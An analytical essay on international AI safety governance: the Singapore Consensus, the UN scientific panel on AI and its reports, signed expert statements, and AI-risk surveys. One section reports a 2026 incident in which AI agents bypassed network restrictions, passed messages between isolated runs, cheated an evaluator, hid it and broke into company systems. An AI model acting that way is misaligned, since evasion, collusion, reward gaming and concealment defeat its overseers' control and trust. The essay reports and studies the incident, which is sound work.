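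In January 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, announced a national plan for AI research. In her speech, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, she mentioned the Singapore Consensus and said the government was considering a second meeting. JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* reports that the plan provides S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, after more than S$500 million from 2019 to 2023. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), lists responsible AI among the plan's priorities.

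But responsible AI was already a research theme in the Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0*, which predates the Consensus. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025), a call for research on AI governance, dates from 15 April 2025, eleven days before the conference. The minister's speech is therefore only weak evidence of a link between the Consensus and the plan.

The UK AI Security Institute runs a closely related grant programme, the Alignment Project. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. Three of the institute's staff contributed to the 2025 Consensus, which also drew on the institute's research agenda, so any match between the grants and the Consensus's priorities could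 mean that the Consensus reflected the institute's existing plans.

Other funders have similar connections. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* covers ways to understand, predict and control risks from advanced AI, and a Schmidt employee contributed to the 2025 edition of the Consensus. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invites research on what happens when many AI agents interact. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others support the call, which is also described in *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. It builds on several papers that the Consensus also cites, which suggests that both had common sources. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and has over $10 million from developers and philanthropists.

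Safety institutes have also run joint tests on topics the Consensus covers. Singapore AISI's web page on the 2026 edition describes a study with its Korean counterpart on whether AI agents can do routine work without leaking data, and a testing challenge with participants from 14 countries. Singapore had run a similar regional challenge before officials wrote *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary on the first edition.

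The Consensus may have had more influence on diplomacy. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Both editions had recommended shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest. But the idea was already being discussed before the first edition, and the growing number of incidents gave governments reason enough to take it up.

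Outside criticism of the Consensus seems scarce. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by officials at the agency that helped coordinate the Consensus, calls it "not merely a list of ideas" but does not name any funding that resulted from it. Bengio and colleagues are more critical of their own edition, noting that participants came from only some parts of the world and that it was drafted in English.

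### How to measure an effect

Researchers would need a comparison group, because counting grants on the listed topics before and after April 2025 would be inconclusive for the same reason as the count of NIH grants. They could build one from the thirteen sources that the drafting committee used, by listing every research proposal in them and marking the ones that the Consensus kept. People who did not know which proposals were marked would then sort funded projects by topic. They would need clear rules, because some topics fit more than one area. For instance, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can count as part of an AI system or as a control on it.

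Suppose that grants on the topics the Consensus kept rose from 100 in the two years before the conference to 180 in the two years after it, while grants on the omitted topics rose from 50 to 80, or by 60 per cent. If grants on the kept topics had grown at the same rate, they would have reached 160, so the Consensus might account for the other 20. But the committee may have chosen topics that were already becoming popular, so the researchers would also have to check that both groups had been growing at the same rate before 2025. An increase among funders with no staff on the contributors' list would be the most convincing evidence, since those funders could not have written their own plans into the text.

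If the organisers released the committee's original draft, it would allow a closer comparison, between topics that participants added at the last moment and topics they removed. Both groups were probably borderline cases, so if the added topics later attracted more money, existing popularity would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

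## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Small groups of organisers chose who wrote the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider mandate, because the United Nations General Assembly voted on its 40 members. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, four months after its first meeting, and in September it published a brief on a serious AI incident. Its texts do not need government approval, but the resolution that created the panel has no rule for settling disagreements among members.

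### Forty members and a contested vote

The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. According to its *FAQ*, the panel must produce a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military, and may add briefs on subjects it considers pressing. The panel is supposed to inform governments without telling them what to do. Governments discuss the yearly assessment at a UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

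More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for panel members in autumn 2025. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two from any country. He had to weigh expertise against a balance of regions, disciplines and gender, and to consider governments' nominations.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members for three years by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*). The United States had asked for the recorded vote and argued that the panel overstepped the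 UN's mandate, while Ukraine was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions (Particle.news, *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*). Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a Philippine journalist who has won the Nobel Peace Prize.

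### Who can change the text

Governments had argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations from experience in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they settled for a vague resolution. The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out its procedures themselves, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member governments sets them.

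Earlier proposals had contained more detailed rules. A UN draft from March 2025 proposed an advisory committee of 40 people and a separate committee of 20 experts. A month later, a paper from an Oxford research group, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), suggested replacing the 40 people with 40 member states.

| | Oxford proposal | Panel as created |
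|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15 to 20, with no current ties to industry or government | 40, who must disclose their interests |
| Role of governments | A council of 40 states approves the experts and the yearly report | The General Assembly appoints the experts but does not approve their reports |
| Changes to the experts' text | Two-thirds of the council must agree | Governments have no power to make any |
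| Dissent | Any state can add a footnote, and the experts include all credible positions | The founding resolution has no rule |

If all 40 states had voted, an amendment would have needed 27 votes. The thirteen delegations that recorded reservations in Berlin about the IPCC's income groups would have been 14 votes short of deleting the graphs, even if all of them had sat on the Oxford council, though each could have added a footnote. The finished report would also have needed 27 votes, so any 14 states could have refused to approve it. The proposal would have ended the single-country veto, but politics would still have affected the process.

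The panel as created gives governments less power over the text than the IPCC does or the Oxford proposal would have. It also has weaker protection against conflicts of interest than the Oxford proposal. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Morse and colleagues would have kept such people off the main expert committee and allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

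In a disclaimer to its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the contents as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". The disclaimer gives no threshold for broad consensus, so readers cannot distinguish a claim that 39 members accepted from one that 25 accepted.

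### What the preliminary report found

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue, and plans its next annual report for the second Dialogue in May 2027. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to its web page on the report (*Preliminary Report*). The panel is most definite where it can cite measurements or documented cases. It says that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. It also says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI agents have already violated their instructions.

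The panel is less definite about the future. It says advanced AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". That rate comes from one study, which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over two years, doubling every four months would make the tasks 64 times as long, while doubling every seven months would make them about 11 times as long.

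The panel also thinks governments face an "evidence dilemma", a phrase that the International AI Safety Report uses too. That report covers the downsides of both acting too early and waiting, but the UN panel's summary mentions only that it may be too late to act by the time evidence exists. This omission makes the dilemma sound more like an argument for acting quickly.

The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus. Its report's table of contents lists a section on gaps in the evidence but none on differing views, and conflicting results appear within the findings. On jobs, for example, the panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, then Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats this disagreement between studies as a difference between countries,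 calling it evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, and the panel does not say in that passage whether the two studies covered similar people or periods.

Both co-chairs spoke more strongly at the launch. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that on its present course "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises". In its summary, the panel claims only that the gains are not automatic and depend on good governance. News reports that quote a co-chair may therefore give readers a more definite view than the 40 members agreed on.

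### Two objections to the report

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the second in its AI Act a year later. The UN panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio thinks this kind of definition draws attention to what machines do and away from the companies that choose their training data and goals. He compares it unfavourably with the IPCC's statements that people cause global warming.

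Elsewhere in the report, the panel does name those responsible, writing that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But his objection is still reasonable, because a government may copy the definition into a law without those passages. He has less support for his view that the definition reflects Bengio's concern with AI as a threat to human survival. The wording could equally have come from any of the other members, or from the OECD's 2023 text, which had already removed the reference to people from its definition.

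The other objection is that the panel has not shown it is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but leaves out the amounts, the conditions and the members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

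They also say the panel "presents a smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate is to show where experts disagree. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority views and records of its deliberations. These requests seem reasonable. The NIH panels' reviewers asked for much the same in 1990, and the changes would not slow the UN panel much.

Some of their other points are weaker. They found it unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports, but according to the *FAQ*, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. They also complain that frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more attention than everyday harms and inequality, and note that this matches the interests of some prominent members. Yet the panel gives whole sections to industry concentration, neglected languages, the global AI divide and human rights. Some of these topics no longer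 have their own sections in the International AI Safety Report.

Before the report appeared, Oweke had pointed out that a scientific panel's findings lose credibility if governments have too much influence over it, but that governments may ignore the findings if they have no influence. The new panel is fairly independent, so it can publish quickly and without watering down its text to satisfy a government. Its independence also means that no government is committed to its findings. The country with most of the leading AI developers voted against its membership.

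### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, the panel had an early chance to show how fast it could work. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed restrictions on their network access and exchanged messages between test runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps.

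OpenAI published its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The panel released a brief on the incident 26 days later, in time for a gathering of world leaders in New York. That is very fast for an international body, but according to its own summary (*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*), the panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. It released the text as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. Any important mistake in the companies' records could therefore have passed into the brief.

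In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says that it separated what the incident shows from what might happen later:

| | What happened in 2026 | What it may mean for later systems |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People stopped the activity | This does not show that they will keep control of more capable agents |
| Concealment | Agents cheated and tried to hide it | Greater capability can help agents find loopholes and hide their actions |
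| Spread | The break-in reached a second company | A failure could cross company and national borders |
| Severe loss of control | It did not happen | The panel gives no estimate of its probability or timing |

The investigations support the left-hand column well. The right-hand column depends on the wider research and on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. In the brief, the panel acknowledges that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely. This is more open than the summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which left out the experts' disagreement about how likely loss of control is. The press release is less careful than the brief in places. Its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one incident, even with other research behind it.

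Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They also argue that if developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and do not enforce the rules, harmful shortcuts become the logical choice. They think the panel should have focused on the company's legal liability rather than on technical ways to align AI.

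Tucker and colleagues also object to language that makes the agents sound human. The panel wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, which it said followed from corporate choices. But it then wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues are right that this goes beyond describing behaviour, because a record of what agents wrote is good evidence of what they did next but weaker evidence of a motive.

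The two sides disagree less about the causes of the break-in than the critics' title suggests. The critics' explanation is close to what many researchers mean by misalignment, in which training rewards a system for something its developers did not want. The panel said in the press release that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". These accounts are compatible, since a company can be negligent and its agents also hard to control. The main disagreement is over remedies. The panel discussed liability but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Its critics think existing liability for corporate misconduct already gives governments enough reason to act.

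### People on more than one list

At least six people had leading or advisory roles in two or more of the three international documents on AI:

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-chair of the UN panel, chair of the International AI Safety Report, organiser of the Singapore Consensus |
| Teresa Ludermir | Member of the UN panel, senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Member of the UN panel, senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report |
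| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, organiser of the Singapore Consensus |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, organiser of the Singapore Consensus |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific adviser on the 2026 Safety Report, helped to lead the Singapore Consensus |

This count is a minimum because it excludes the experts whom governments nominated to advise on the Safety Report and the ordinary participants in the Singapore meetings. Only Bengio is known to have worked on all three. At least 3 of the UN panel's 40 members also worked on the Safety Report. That is a small share, but it includes the person who chairs one group and co-chairs the other. A chair can influence which questions a group asks and which drafts it starts from, even without an extra vote.

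The documents also share sources. The Singapore organisers' first draft drew on the Safety Report. The Safety Report uses measurements from METR, which also carried out one of the main investigations behind the UN brief.

Agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because a mistake by a shared leader or in a shared source can appear in all of them. If, for illustration, their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the formula for correlated experts would make the three documents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

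None of this makes their shared conclusions wrong. All three groups warn that some AI systems can detect when they are being tested. Readers can check that claim against experiments by different developers and outside testers. Support for it depends much more on the number of separate experiments than on the number of documents that cite them. Nobody can check forecasts yet, so readers have to rely more on the experts' judgement, and the overlap matters more.

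The UN panel could still provide a partly independent check, since most of its members had no leading role in the other two projects and come from a wider range of countries and disciplines. How much their agreement adds depends on whether they examined the claims themselves or accepted a draft that reflected the co-chair's earlier work. The records of deliberation that Tucker and colleagues asked for would help show which they did. If the records showed that members new to these projects had challenged a claim about loss of control and then been persuaded by the evidence, the claim's appearance in a second document would be stronger support for it.

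## Signed statements and surveys of AI researchers

The UN panel reports a broad consensus without saying how many of its 40 members accept each claim. Signed statements and surveys both supply numbers, but a signed statement counts only the people who agree to sign it. Survey researchers ask everyone in a sample the same question, including people who would have refused to sign, and record how much their answers differ.

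### Three statements and their signatories

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Meta's leaders did not sign, and the release gives no reason.

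HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the center kept the text short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. That worked, because signing committed nobody to a probability, a law or a budget. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent within twenty years could sign alongside someone who put it at 1 per cent this century and reasoned that a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is as bad, on average, as 80 million deaths.

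The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produce longer statements from smaller groups. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth meeting, held in London that year. Participants talk for two or three days and sign a text that comes out of the discussion, so they have more chance to influence it than most signatories do. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists between 19 and 32 signatories for each of the first four statements, including staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings. Six people, among them Bengio, Russell and Yao, signed all four, so the statements are far from independent of one another.

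The third statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dates from 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that scientists and celebrities were calling for a prohibition on developing AI vastly more capable than people. Under the statement, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such AI "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Anyone can sign, and more than 71,000 people have. Few of them can be AI researchers, so the total is very weak evidence of expert opinion.

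| Statement | What a signatory supports | A belief that fits | A conflicting belief that also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, 2023 | Making the risk a global priority | Companies should stop building more powerful systems | A careful company should build them first |
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | No AI should "unduly increase its power" | An agent that rents extra computers has crossed the line | Only an agent that seizes them has |
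| Superintelligence, 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe | Scientists will never be able to agree on that | They could agree within a few years |

The conflict in the last row was visible at the launch. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "experts want to ban it". The press release and the statement also define superintelligence differently. The statement's preamble describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most" tasks, a threshold that developers would reach sooner.

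The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2023 statement, collected objections to the new one in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argued that people would not enjoy signing any version that explained how the prohibition would work. As Mowshowitz understands him, Ball thinks enforcement would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the condition that someone first show it to be safe, because he did not see how the necessary research could go on under a prohibition. Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser at the White House, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

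Tegmark answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict. Tegmark is right that a principle can come before a plan, but Ball had identified the issue most likely to split the coalition. The text also does not specify who would certify the scientific consensus. If nearly every expert had to agree, a few doubters could keep the prohibition in force indefinitely. If a majority were enough, the result would depend on who counted as an expert.

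### Whether the statements moved money or research

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made the most measurable request, asking AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories presented their red lines to Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. No company or government appears to have adopted the one-third target.

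There is better evidence that these statements affect what people study. In September 2024 the signatories of the Venice statement asked governments to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their rivalry over AI. One of them, Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, later co-wrote the 2025 paper about which safety research rivals could share, and the Singapore Consensus then used that paper. This is a plausible route from a statement to a research agenda, although the same few people were involved at every step. The superintelligence statement has also prompted at least one research paper on what the prohibition it calls for could look like in practice.

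The 2023 statement was instead meant to open up discussion, according to its preamble, reprinted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. The preamble said that experts found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Governments met at Bletchley Park five months later and agreed to support the International AI Safety Report. The statement may have helped, but the rapid spread of chatbots had already given them reason to act.

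A statement can also harm its cause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Mowshowitz welcomed the letter at the time but now thinks it was a mistake, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. Organisers still use the format, and in July 2026 more than 200 economists, researchers and executives signed "We Must Act Now", a warning about AI's economic effects (described by the law firm CMS, 2026).

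### What surveys add

For two years the standard survey was the one that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one question, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Everyone in that group could have signed the 2023 statement, and so could many of those who answered 1 per cent.

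Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same experts roughly every month. Bengio and colleagues used its forecasts in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, and accurate forecasters can win prizes.

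The panel's forecasts can be compared with a sentence in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice statement, about AI that "meets and surpasses human intelligence". In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and it reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

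| The Venice sentence | The panel |
|---|---|
| "Experts agree these AI systems are likely" | The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance before 2100 |
| "in the coming decades" | If it happens, a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065 |
| "many of them believing they will arrive imminently" | In 2025 most of the panel rejected company leaders' dates of 2026 to 2029 |

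The sentence is compatible with the forecasts but leaves out the one chance in five that AGI does not arrive this century. Readers can easily miss this in the survey too, because the institute's headline gives 2050 as the median date, which assumes that AGI arrives at all. Multiplying each chance by the 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century gives about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived falls some years after 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

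The dates in the table describe the median expert's own uncertainty, not disagreement between experts. If two engineers both say a flood could reach 0 to 20 metres, they are uncertain but agree, whereas if one says 4 to 6 metres and the other says 14 to 16, each is fairly confident but they disagree. Murphy and colleagues separated the two by comparing the width of each expert's range with the distance between the experts' averages. Across all the questions that allowed this comparison, 49 per cent of the variation was individual uncertainty and 51 per cent was disagreement. Many consensus documents use the phrase "experts are uncertain", which can refer to either.

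The experts disagreed greatly on some questions. A quarter thought AI-discovered drugs would earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10 per cent. Yet computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups. Most of the disagreement was within each profession, so balancing the professions on a panel would not ensure that it heard the full range of views. In medicine, by contrast, a panel's mix of specialties can tilt its conclusions.

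### Who answers

Murphy and colleagues drew up a list of 4,013 candidates, of whom 280, or 7 per cent, took part. Most of the other panel members seem to have come through recommendations. The participation rate was 11 per cent for policy specialists but only 3 per cent for people in industry. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of respondents. Among respondents, 28 per cent had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. The definition of such ties was broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

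Such gaps can change an average. Suppose that people with ties to the movement put some risk at 20 per cent on average and everyone else put it at 5 per cent. If the first group makes up 28 per cent of respondents, the overall average is 9.2 per cent. Reducing that group's weight to 14 per cent lowers the average to 7.1 per cent. Murphy and colleagues corrected for several traits at once in this way and found that their main results hardly changed, but the method can correct only for traits that they measured. If the few company employees who replied think differently from colleagues who were too busy or not allowed to reply, giving more weight to the replies they did receive from employees could make the error worse.

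Self-selection has a larger effect when nobody controls the sample. Attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 extinction question. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure, though the adapted wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the difference. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A reporter could accurately attribute any of these figures to people who have thought about AI risk.

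### What the question says

The threshold for a catastrophe matters as much as the sample. These figures come from the panel's May–June 2026 round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and from *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a Delphi study of 272 experts:

| Survey | Event | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62 per cent |
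| Delphi study | One type of AI risk causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" within five years | Over 10 per cent for each of 18 types |
| Forecasting panel | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people by 2050 | 1 per cent if progress is slow, 5 per cent if it is rapid |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If the Delphi study's 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring within five years would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. The panel gave its much smaller event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, or about 16 per cent overall. The risks are surely not independent, which would lower the 85 per cent considerably. The clause about intangible impacts may explain much of the remaining gap, since an expert could apply it to lost trust in the news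 without expecting any deaths.

The format of the answer can matter even more when the probabilities are small. In research the institute published in 2023, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 per cent. Others, who completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, had a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People who rarely think about tiny probabilities may pick a small round percentage without meaning it literally, so an answer of 1 or 5 per cent deserves less trust than one of 40 per cent.

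Even a carefully written survey question can lead to a misleading headline. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert could answer 23 per cent because they were sure that 23 per cent of panellists would choose it, or because they saw a 23 per cent chance that all of them would. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the wording. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, made a similar complaint about a later summary, saying that the full report told "a very different story". The survey organisers, unlike most consensus panels, had published enough detail for outsiders to catch the problem.

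### Why experts disagree, and whether talking helps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry read more about the subject. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and surveying everyone again later.

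In written explanations from the 2026 round on catastrophes, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That question is about society, so expertise in machine learning is of limited help with it.

The institute has tested whether discussion brings the two sides together. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated long-term risks and tried to persuade each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* mentions plans to reward people for persuasive arguments. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and superforecasters at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people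 changed their minds.

The institute then ran a smaller project on AI, an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people who disagreed about it tried to find out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither side moved much towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, since their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer: the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance of severe harm from AI and the sceptics 30 per cent.

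These results differ from those of the laboratory experiments in which groups talked themselves into agreement. The students had to choose one candidate together, whereas the forecasters could each keep their own number. If the same 22 people had needed to sign a joint text, they would probably have written something like "experts disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe this century", which would hide a more than hundredfold gap in their estimates.

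### Opinions and outcomes

Researchers who publish machine-learning papers know how AI systems work, but few of them have studied wars, pandemics or how governments respond to danger. They have also struggled to predict AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date AI researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It leaves open whether they had learned from recent progress or were repeating an old habit of predicting such AI in 15 to 25 years.

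Forecasts with early deadlines are a better guide to how much to trust the panel. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that METR's 80 per cent time horizon for software tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the forecasting round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

In 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which one had been solved by 2025. The median estimate was 60 per cent, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent and another quarter put it below 30 per cent. These figures show how much the experts disagreed, but not whose reasons were better.

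The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and to check whether the people who forecast the near future well also agree with each other about the distant future. If they do, their estimates of catastrophic risk would deserve more weight than the panel's median.
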